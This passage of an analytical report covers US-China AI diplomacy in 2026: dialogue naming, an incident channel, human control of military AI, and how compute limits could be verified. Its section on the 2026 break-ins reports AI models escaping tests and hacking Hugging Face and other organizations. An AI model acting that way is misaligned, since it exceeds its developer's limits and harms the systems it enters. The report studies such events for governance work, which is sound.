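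Beijing had reasons to share that aim. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, warned just before the summit that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It cited Mythos as an example of how fast AI was advancing. Anthropic, an American company, had released the model only to selected organizations because the model was skilled at hacking.

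But the two governments could easily disagree about what Bessent's aim required. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest models that anyone can download, and anyone outside government counts as a non-state actor. Washington could therefore read an agreement to stop the spread of powerful models as a reason for China to restrict what its companies release. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai objected to something like this at the time of the summit, writing that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange as security threats. She also said China would not accept risk assessments that the United States had defined alone.

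China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a wider agenda before the summit, saying the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". That phrase could cover almost any safety issue, including the behaviour of American companies.

The governments had most likely not settled the purpose of the dialogue when they announced it. Bessent said talks could start within four to eight weeks, a timetable Beijing did not confirm, and they began about 18 weeks after the visit. Beijing may also have kept quiet on purpose, to avoid accepting Washington's agenda. Both explanations fit the evidence, and both may be true. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford University forum, also describes the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

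### AI in the trade talks

The first session took place over the weekend of September 19, during trade talks in the United States. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported it two days later. On September 24, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesman for China's Ministry of Commerce called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. This was accurate, because the Geneva talks had taken place outside that mechanism.

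Foreign policy and national security officials led both delegations in Geneva, but in 2026 the US Treasury and China's Ministry of Commerce, which were also negotiating tariffs, took over. This change probably made the talks easier to start, because the trade officials were already meeting regularly. It also let either government more easily demand a trade concession in return for cooperation on AI. Neither government has explained how its trade officials would deal with a military accident or a dangerous biological experiment, and the lead ministries may change again.

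At these talks, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Berkowitz reports that Bessent focused on setting up the channel, which some compared to the Cold War "red telephone". Neither government limited the channel to national security threats when it announced the results a week later. The Chinese may have rejected the limit, or the negotiators may have left it for later.

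### The September texts, side by side

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on September 25. Late that night, the White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Within hours, China's state news agency, Xinhua, published its own version, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The American wording below is from the fact sheet as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

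| | White House | Xinhua | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "A dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)", or "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in the official list of results | Deliberate; close to certain |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They "agreed to establish" it | Probably loose drafting |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "AI-related risks and benefits" | The name only |
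| Next meeting | An "exchange" that will occur "by November 2026" | A "round" to be held "in November" | Unsettled, or a matter of translation |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" | The name is deliberate; "related" may come from translation |

Apart from the name, the two versions match almost clause by clause. Both describe a dialogue about risks and benefits, then a meeting in the autumn, then a channel for incidents. The governments almost certainly worked from a common draft, and each used its own name. The phrase "risks and benefits" is broad enough to cover both Bessent's concern about non-state actors and Chinese hopes for technical exchange, and it commits neither side to discussing any particular danger.

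The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump had been promoting the term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, and he had said that it would appear in all American documents.

Chinese officials did not adopt the American term. Xinhua's English report that same Saturday used "artificial intelligence" and did not mention an agreement about names. On September 28 China again referred to AI, calling dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing the technology, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting in November, only Trump used the American term.

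Translation cannot explain this, because Xinhua was writing in English and could have copied the new name. Trump's reason for the change also makes little sense in Chinese. The usual Chinese term for AI is *rengong zhineng*, and *rengong* means "man-made", as in a man-made lake, and doesn't much suggest fakery. Chinese has a separate term for superintelligence, *chaoji zhineng*, which experts use for AI far beyond human ability. If Chinese officials used that term for all AI, they would lose a useful distinction.

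It is harder to know what Xi said to Trump. He may have agreed politely, or accepted that the Americans could use whatever word they liked, and the White House may have described this as an agreement between the two leaders. Xi may also have agreed outright and then let his officials carry on as before. As far as is known, Beijing has not publicly contradicted the White House's claim. That silence resembles what happened in December 1978, when China agreed not to contradict an American statement about Taiwan that it did not accept. But the negotiators in 1978 had discussed the silence beforehand, and nobody has shown that the two sides did so over the name.

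Washington and Beijing use different names but, for now, seem to mean the same thing. This is the reverse of constructive ambiguity, in which governments read one phrase differently, as they did with Resolution 242. The difference in names is harmless as long as Washington uses "super intelligence" for all AI. It would become a problem if a later American official took the term in the experts' sense and argued that an accident with an ordinary AI system was not an "SI incident".

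One small change in the American text went the other way. After the May visit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a relationship of strategic stability "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". In September the phrase became "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Mutual respect comes first in Beijing's standard list of principles for the relationship, so the word may well be a Chinese request. If so, the Americans accepted a Chinese word in their document even though the Chinese kept the American one out of theirs. But "respect" is common in diplomacy, and the White House could have added it without being asked.

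The governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China has argued since before Geneva for global governance through the United Nations. In May, Cai had written that AI governance must not become a club for a few technological powers and must include poorer countries. The difference is deliberate on both sides, and officials can leave it unresolved because they can exchange views without agreeing on what should follow.

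### What did Xi agree to in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent said in a CNBC interview that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes him at length. He described the agreement in three ways that differ in scope. The table compares them with the Lima sentence and with Xi's remark in Xinhua's readout.

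| Statement | Which decisions it covers | What humans do | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | The use of nuclear weapons | Keep control | Both governments, in nearly the same words |
| Bessent, first description | "Any military decisions that SI makes" | Are "always" involved | Bessent, who attributes it to both leaders |
| Bessent, second description | "Major military actions" | Do not let SI be "autonomous" | As above |
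| Bessent, third description | The launch of a "major military operation" | Are involved | As above |
| Xi in Shenzhen | AI in general | Keep it under their control | China, as Xi's own view |

The first description would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the third would do so only if one drone attack counts as a major operation. The third would also let a commander order an attack and leave the rest to machines, because a human would have been involved at the launch. Bessent was speaking in a short television interview and may not have chosen his words carefully. His first description is unlikely to be what the two governments intended. The Pentagon's directive of January 2023 required only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which did not rule out weapons that pick their own targets. A promise to involve a human in every military decision would have gone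 well beyond that, and the Treasury secretary would have been a surprising choice to announce it.

There is little public evidence that Xi agreed. Xinhua reported his call for AI to stay under human control but did not present it as an agreement between the two leaders. Chinese readouts usually consist mostly of Xi's own words, so the omission does not prove Bessent wrong. But Beijing did publish what the two sides had agreed about AI after Lima and again in September, so the omission from its Shenzhen readout is some evidence against Bessent's account.

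The American record adds little. The White House release *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026) promotes Trump's Fox News interview from Shenzhen and is not a readout of the meeting. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought at least minimal guardrails would be good but had not discussed how to define them, according to a secondhand report, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the same period he said he opposed strong regulation of AI. At a press conference on November 20, he suggested that the two countries could work together on safeguards, then added, "Whoever wins SI wins", as quoted in Shen and Wang's *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

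The two presidents also issued a declaration with Russia on the day they met. They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration would have been a natural place to renew the Lima sentence and add Russia to it. Shen and Wang's newspaper summary of the declaration does not mention AI, though it may omit a clause that does.

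The gap between Bessent's account and Xinhua's has at least three plausible explanations. Xi may have made a general remark about human control, which Trump welcomed and Bessent later described as an agreement. The leaders may have agreed in principle and left the wording to officials, in which case neither government has a text to publish yet. Or Beijing may have accepted the principle but not wanted to publish a limit on its armed forces three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips. The second explanation best fits the vague American language, but the evidence for choosing among them is weak. A Chinese statement that the two leaders had reached a "consensus" on military AI would largely confirm Bessent's claim.

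Bessent said "involved" where Xi and the Lima text have "control". The two words are different in both English and Chinese, so the gap does not look like a mistranslation. A person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, so the choice of word will matter if the governments ever write the understanding down. By November 28, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

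### The November round and the incident channel

It is unclear whether the next round of the AI dialogue took place in November. Reports of the Shenzhen summit describe what Trump and Xi said to each other about AI but mention no separate meeting of officials on the subject. They also mention the first meeting of the new trade council on November 13, which suggests that an AI round would have been reported too. This is weak evidence, since officials may have met privately or on the sidelines of another meeting.

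The two September texts make the question harder to answer. The Americans promised an "exchange" by November, and a conversation between the presidents could count as one. The Korea Times took the phrase to refer to their meeting in Shenzhen, though the White House had not said so. The Chinese promised a "round" of the dialogue, which the Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), understood to mean a dialogue specifically on AI. That sounds more like a meeting of officials with an agenda. If only the presidents talked, Washington could say the exchange had happened on time while Beijing said the round was still to come. The negotiators probably did not plan this, because neither side gains much from it.

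Even less is known about the channel for incidents. In September the two governments agreed to establish it, but they have not publicly said what counts as an incident, which offices would run the channel, whether it is working or whether anyone has used it. Their public texts do not conflict on this point, because both omit the same details. Nixon and Zhou privately settled much of what they left vague in 1972. The negotiators of the channel may have done the same, but they probably did not have time, because the American proposal for an alert system was only about a week old when the leaders announced the channel.

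In September China's Foreign Ministry said the two sides would sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, ABC News reports. Neither government has explained which channel an officer should use if a military AI system causes an accident, or whether the trade officials who negotiated the AI channel would hear about it. Even with an agreed channel, the other side may not answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States.

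Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the Group of 20 summit of large economies in Miami. Officials could use the meeting to publish a text on military AI, name the offices at each end of the channel or confirm that the November round took place. The tariff truce and the planned tariff cuts will also be on the agenda, according to AsiaOne, and both have firmer deadlines than anything the two governments have promised about AI.

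## Which terms of an AI agreement can stay open, and which must be exact?

The more an AI agreement requires the two governments to do, the more exact its wording has to be. A statement by two presidents that AI should serve humanity can stay open because nobody has to act on it immediately. But an inspector in a data centre needs an exact limit to compare with the meter reading.

| Provision | Possible example | What can stay open | What must be exact |
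|---|---|---|---|
| Shared principle | AI should remain under human control | Almost everything | Nothing, as long as neither side treats it as a duty |
| Habit of talking | Officials meet twice a year about AI risks | Purpose, agenda, even the name of the technology | Dates and the offices that attend |
| Warning after an incident | Each government tells the other about serious failures of its companies' systems | Cause and blame | The trigger, the sender, the recipient and the deadline |
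| Restraint on one's own conduct | No AI system may decide to use a nuclear weapon | Each side's reasons | The forbidden act, the systems it covers and any exceptions |
| Limit the other side must check | Nobody trains a model above a set amount of computation | Why the limit exists | The unit, the counting rule, the margin of error and the inspectors' access |

At the Bandung conference in 1955, Zhou Enlai urged Asian and African governments to seek common ground while reserving their differences, a phrase Chinese diplomats have long used for loose agreement on principles. Xiao Junyong, a law professor in Beijing, recommends much the same for AI in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (2026). But Xiao would not leave every difference open, and also wants the two countries to set "clearer safety thresholds" for high-risk uses.

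Talks need a calendar more than they need a purpose. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency comes. Officials can arrive with different aims and still learn whom to telephone. They get less from the habit if the two capitals cannot agree on whether the last meeting took place, which could happen over the round due in November 2026. (The State Council's English text, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, promises an "exchange", as the White House did. Xinhua's word "round" was therefore probably a matter of translation.)

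A promise to limit one's own conduct is harder to word, because the government that makes it also interprets it, usually in private. When its engineers and commanders ask what they may still do, a loose term gives its lawyers room to say yes, and the other government sees only the result. If the other side must check the limit, the wording must also be exact enough for both governments to be able to prove a breach. The United States could not prove that the Soviet SS-19 violated SALT I, because the agreement did not define a "heavy" missile.

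The order in the table is only a rule of thumb. Two governments could specify exactly how long an officer must study a target before approving an attack, but neither would see the other's officers do it. Exact wording helps more with a warning, because officials on both sides have to use it.

### Forty documents in two languages

Negotiators might hope that the two countries already use the important terms the same way. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English have compared more than 40 Chinese and US AI policy documents, some by governments and some by companies, in their original languages. They classified the risks each document raises and the ways it proposes to govern AI, using a scheme adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies.

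The researchers found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects. Documents from both countries express concern about unreliable systems and about algorithms that outsiders cannot understand. They also support involving many kinds of organizations in governing AI, and predict that AI itself will make some activities safer.

This is good evidence about what officials could put on an agenda, but weaker evidence that they mean the same thing, because two documents can raise the same subject and call for different solutions. On transparency, for example, Chinese companies have had to file details of some recommendation algorithms with the internet regulator since 2022, and the public may never see those details. An American company that promises transparency usually means that it will publish a report. The research also ended in 2025, before the Trump administration's executive order and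 memorandum on AI security of June 2026.

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements and found experts in both countries who worried about AI that escapes human control or rapidly improves itself. But they had searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they could not measure how common the worry was in either country. A better test of whether American and Chinese officials understand a term the same way would be to ask them about the same ten cases and compare their answers.

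### One word for safety and security

*Anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security, would probably do badly in such a test. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares American, European and Chinese policy texts, counts 196 uses of the word in the Chinese texts. That is about half the count for "artificial intelligence", but *anquan* has the most connections to the other key terms. Chinese officials evidently use it when discussing almost every part of AI policy.

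A 2024 Chinese technical standard, which Wasil and Durgin quote, requires companies that offer generative AI to treat with caution any model able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The companies must also guard against content that "incites the subversion of state power", and suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. An American negotiator would gladly discuss models that copy themselves, but could not promise to help suppress political speech.

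The emphasis of *anquan* matters as well as its range of meanings. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, China's first national standards on AI *anquan* concentrate on present harms and give less attention to the dangers of the most advanced models. Western readers who see only a translation can miss this. Chinese AI companies have signed a pledge whose English version promises "AI safety and security", and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw in it a "surprising consensus" between developers in the two countries. China Media Project (2025) replied that the search for common ground should not hide how differently China views AI. Both may be right, because a company can fear a runaway model and still spend most of its *anquan* budget on controlling content.

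English speakers also blur safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) points out that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and kept the same initials. The paper proposes a separate Chinese word for security, *anbaoxing*, based on a term from international relations and public governance. A treaty could adopt it, but a new word that few Chinese engineers use would do little by itself to remove the ambiguity.

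*Anquan* can therefore remain in the title of a dialogue or in a statement of principle, where each side can pursue its own agenda under it. It would cause disputes in a duty to report "serious AI *anquan* incidents". Beijing could complain, with some support from the Chinese text, that Washington had failed to report an American chatbot for spreading separatist material. Washington could answer that the English text does not cover such incidents. The drafters can avoid this by listing the events they mean, such as a model that copies itself onto computers its developer does not control.

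### Three kinds of human control

"Human control" is ambiguous in both English and Chinese. If an officer sends out 20 armed drones, it could mean that the officer must approve each target before the drones attack, that the drones attack unless the officer sees something wrong and objects, or that the officer can only call off the mission. Even approval can be nearly meaningless when time is short, since an officer with two minutes for 20 targets has six seconds for each.

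China has published a definition of autonomous weapons that makes the problem concrete. In a paper for UN talks in April 2018, it listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills or maims regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

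The Pentagon's definition is much wider and covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. The table applies both definitions. It follows the usual reading of China's, which requires a weapon to have all five characteristics.

| Weapon | Autonomous by the Pentagon's definition? | Autonomous by China's 2018 definition? |
|---|---|---|
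| An operator steers a drone to each target | No | No |
| A drone chooses its targets, but an operator can recall it | Yes | No |
| A drone chooses radar sites in a fixed area, and nobody can recall it | Yes | No, because it does not attack regardless of the target |
| A drone kills anyone it meets, keeps learning, and nobody can recall it | Yes | Yes |

China said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using such weapons. Under its own definition, the ban would require it to give up very little, because few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop or aim. The United States uses the wide definition but doesn't ban the weapons it covers. American participants in unofficial talks with Chinese experts did not immediately see the difference between the two definitions. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said that "it took us a while to understand"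 the Chinese definition, according to ICAS, a research institute in Washington.

Recent statements have not narrowed the gap. In July 2026 Xi urged countries to keep AI "always under human control", according to Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University. Xiao Junyong wants human judgment at "every pivotal decision point", and Bessent spoke of "major" military actions. Under either "pivotal" or "major", each army can decide which decisions are important enough. Xiao Junyong also proposes a ban on combining nuclear weapons with autonomous systems. This would go further than the Lima sentence because it could rule out an unmanned submarine with nuclear missiles even if a president had to order every launch.

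A statement of principle can leave "human control" open to all these meanings. A promise about particular weapons would have to specify what the person does, at which stage, and for which decisions. Even then, a satellite photograph cannot show whether a human approved an attack, so neither government should expect to verify such a promise.

### The break-ins of 2026

The incident channel still has no public threshold for alerts. The State Council's English version refers to "AI incidents", while Xinhua reported "AI-related incidents", which could more easily include a crime committed using AI. In November Bessent said that either government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

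Three sets of cases from 2026 show how much depends on the word "serious". In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but did not know which model the agent ran on. OpenAI said on July 21 that the models were its own and had escaped from a test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

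Two days later Anthropic began reviewing records of its tests. The next day it identified three incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems, and on July 27 it notified the organizations. The break-ins took place between April and July, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Good Morning America's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations on their own* (2026) reports that the organizations had not noticed them.

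In the third case, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics during an exercise in June, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records.

The channel did not exist yet, so Washington had no duty to warn Beijing about any of this. But suppose the same events had happened under an agreement that required a warning after every "serious AI incident".

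| Reading of "serious incident" | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three cases | Australian service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system causes actual harm | Probably | Depends on whether a break-in is harm in itself | Doubtful |
| The system acts outside its developer's limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The effects reach the other country | Perhaps, since Chinese companies publish models there | Only if one of the organizations was Chinese | No |
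| The event threatens national security | Probably not | Depends on the organizations | Perhaps Australia's, but not China's |

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that uses something like the first reading. Its entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies the case as an "AI incident" because it caused harm by disrupting critical infrastructure. The monitor's software generated that judgment, which is not the OECD's official view. People could reasonably dispute whether a site for sharing AI models is critical infrastructure.

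The second reading is the easiest to apply, because a company knows what limits it set, but it is also the broadest. Xiao Qian proposes that the two countries exchange information about "unexpected frontier model behavior", along with cyber incidents and large infrastructure failures. Researchers who test advanced models see unexpected behaviour all the time, so the channel would soon fill with reports that nobody needed. A workable trigger might combine two readings by requiring that the system both left its developer's control and entered or damaged somebody else's system. This would cover all the cases in the table while excluding strange answers in a laboratory.

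**Who has to give the warning?** Developers in one country often build on models from another. Xiao Qian writes, for example, that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the agent that had entered Hugging Face. If an American company lost control of an agent running on a Chinese model, Bessent's phrase about each side's own models could put the duty on either government. The duty fits the government of the company operating the system better than that of the country where the model comes from, because the operator has the records. OpenAI could identify the model when Hugging Face could not. The operator's government would still need a domestic rule requiring companies to tell it quickly.

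**When is the warning due?** Suppose the agreement allows 72 hours. If they are counted from the event, Washington would have broken its promise over the first Anthropic case by early May, more than eleven weeks before the company knew about it. If they are counted from when the company discovers the incident, the warning would have been due on July 27, the day Anthropic told the affected organizations. A company might also want to wait until it has confirmed the cause, which could take weeks. Counting from discovery is fairer, although it rewards a company that does not look hard for incidents.

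**What would silence mean?** Suppose one of the three organizations had been a Chinese hospital, and Chinese investigators had traced the break-in to American computers in May. They would have heard nothing from Washington. The company might not have noticed, or might have noticed and told nobody. American officials might have judged the event not serious enough to report. It might also have been an American intelligence operation. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that such confusion is possible because the two countries lack shared criteria for a warning.

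An exact threshold helps, but it also makes silence more alarming. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Beijing initially thinks that one such break-in in ten is deliberate. Suppose also that Washington sends a warning after 80 percent of real accidents under an exact rule and 30 percent under a vague one, and that it falsely calls 10 percent of deliberate attacks accidents.

| | Exact rule | Vague rule |
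|---|---|---|
| A warning arrives | 73% | 28% |
| The break-in was deliberate, given a warning | 1% | 4% |
| The break-in was deliberate, given silence | 33% | 13% |

The exact rule clears up many more accidents. But when no warning comes, Beijing's estimate of the chance that a break-in was an attack rises from 10 percent to 33 percent, because an honest partner would probably have called. (Of 100 break-ins, 27 would come without a warning, and 9 of those would be attacks.) That inference is reasonable if companies find their accidents within days, but dangerous if they need three months. The negotiators would therefore also have to agree on how one side can ask about an event, and allow the other to answer that it does not yet know.

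A first warning could be short, giving the time, the kind of system affected and an assurance that no government ordered the model's action, without explaining how the model did it. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly suggests that cooperation could begin with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. If Beijing sent no warnings for a year, Washington might not know why. Chinese companies might have had no accidents, or might not have looked for them, or Beijing might have put them in another category.

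### Measuring an "advanced" model

Bessent also wants the two governments to discuss how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Each government can define "advanced" as it likes during talks, but a duty to test advanced models needs a way to decide which models it covers.

The usual measure is a compute threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks. In 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report training above 10²⁶ operations, a rule that Trump revoked in 2025. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for controlling AI internationally. Four specified a ceiling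 on training, and the ceilings ranged from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a factor of a thousand.

For many language models, a common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, called parameters, and D is the number of pieces of text, called tokens, that it processes in training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European figure. If the developer then spends another 20 percent on further training to make the model better at reasoning, the total reaches 1.08 × 10²⁵. Whether the model is "advanced" now depends on whether the rule counts the later stage.

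*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other ways a developer can avoid a threshold. The developer can divide the training among several sites that report separately, adapt an existing model, or use distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. A distilled model may need far less computation than its abilities suggest.

The counting rule would therefore have political effects. Xiao Qian describes an argument in Washington, after China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, over whether Chinese companies had distilled American models. American negotiators might want to count the computation used to train the stronger model as well. Beijing would have little reason to accept a rule that seemed to confirm the accusation and brought more Chinese models under the limit.

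Governments could instead define an advanced model by what it can do, such as its score on a test of hacking skill, which is closer to what worries them. But they would have to agree on the test, keep it secret so that developers could not train for it, and decide how much help a model may get from other software during the test. A compute threshold is easier to apply before training starts, but it goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation.

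### Four ways to check a rule

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, checking that a country has accurately described its declared uses of AI chips and checking that it has no undeclared uses. The paper studies rules on projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and draws on 18 expert interviews. The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 each need a different definition first.

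| Method | What the parties must define first | What nobody can yet check reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Which chips count, and how to compare different models of chip | The location of every chip already sold |
| Data-centre inspection | The number of chips that makes a site subject to inspection | Small or deliberately hidden sites |
| Records of training runs | Which operations belong to one run, and how closely a repeat must match | Whether the records are complete |
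| Monitoring by third parties | What the auditors may see, and which test result is a breach | Whether a model that passes is safe |

Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), so inspectors could track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Chips could also have built-in monitoring, but the paper estimated in June 2025 that secure versions were at least two years away. Until then, inspectors would have to check the chips in person, which requires considerable political will.

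Chips already in use are the larger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for 100 hidden clusters of 10,000 chips each. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 percent of the chips.

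The most detailed text on data centres is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under its Article VII, governments would accept continuous checks on how declared sites use their chips. Inspectors would measure power, heat and network traffic. The parties could also limit the speed of connections between chips, which would allow a site to run existing models but make it hard to train a large new one. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's table of thresholds, the draft would require monitoring of clusters equivalent to as few as 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

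Nobody could find a cluster that small from space. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually find sites with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, which draw some 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The estimate rests mainly on one test, in which a program that recognizes data centres in satellite images found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government that tries to hide its sites might conceal 10,000 chips or more.

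Whether these limits matter depends on the threshold the treaty sets. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach three thresholds, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's top speed.

| Training limit (operations) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
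| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

A country could secretly break a limit of 10²⁵ operations in less than a year at a site that satellites would probably miss. To break a limit of 10²⁷ in the same time, it would need about 100,000 chips, which would be very hard to hide. A higher limit is therefore much easier to verify, but it permits more powerful models. As developers learn to do more with less computation, negotiators would have to lower the limit to keep covering equally dangerous models, and each reduction would make verification harder.

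Inspectors could check a company's records by repeating part of a training run and comparing the results. Small technical differences can change the results even when the records are accurate, so the parties must first agree on how much difference to accept. They must also define what counts as a single run, or a developer could divide a large one into several that each stay below the compute limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of verifying the training compute that companies report. Verification between rivals would therefore require tools that these governments do not yet have for checking their own companies.

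Private auditors could do some of this work. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine checks that the United States could introduce within about a year on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They favour accredited auditors partly because the Commerce Department's export control bureau has few staff, and they suggest that the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. But Beijing would find it hard to accept an auditor as neutral if Washington had accredited it to enforce American export controls. The two governments would have to choose the auditor together or each send their own.

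Baker and colleagues recommend using several independent methods at once, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. They list six: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three need no new technology and could start soonest. The hardware methods would be easy to get around until engineers have built and tested better versions. Whistleblowers also need an exact rule, perhaps more than machines do, because an engineer who risks prison to report a violation must be sure it is one.

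Even perfect measurement would not settle whether a model is safe or whether each country is enforcing the rules on its own companies. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors might prove that a model stayed below a compute limit or a test score without showing that it was safe. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each control works as designed, and do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

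## How could an AI agreement leave disagreements open without inviting charges of bad faith?

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", according to Xinhua's Chinese-language readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026). Xi added that the two countries should constructively manage any differences they cannot yet resolve. If the plan covers AI, officials will have to decide how to write those differences down. The quarrels over Taiwan and the SS-19 turned bitter because a government acted on a reading that its partner had rejected or had never seen. Drafters have several ways to record rival readings before either government acts on one.

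### Writing the disagreement down

Drafters of an AI agreement can state the two sides' differences openly, as Kissinger and Zhou did in 1972. They can also add that working together changes neither side's position, as twelve countries did in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. Seven of those countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the United States and the Soviet Union recognized none of the claims. Under Article IV, a country neither gives up nor recognizes a claim by joining, and nothing it does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force strengthens its claim. With that question set aside, the signatories could agree on precise rules for other matters, banning military bases and letting one another's observers inspect any station at any time.

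The Oslo accords lacked an effective rule that new activity does not strengthen either side's claim, though such a rule works only when the dispute is mainly legal. It can prevent a new research station from improving a legal claim to Antarctica, but a town in the West Bank would be just as hard to remove with the rule in place.

The AI dispute is closer to the Antarctic one. On September 28, 2026, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry whether the new dialogue meant Beijing was adopting the narrower American approach to AI governance. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Washington opposes global governance of AI. Two sentences in a joint text could record both positions and stop people from treating attendance at the dialogue as a concession. Chinese officials would probably welcome this,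 since Bessent said in May that Washington would put "U.S. values" into its AI practices and then "roll those out to the world", as quoted in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

### An exact annex in two languages

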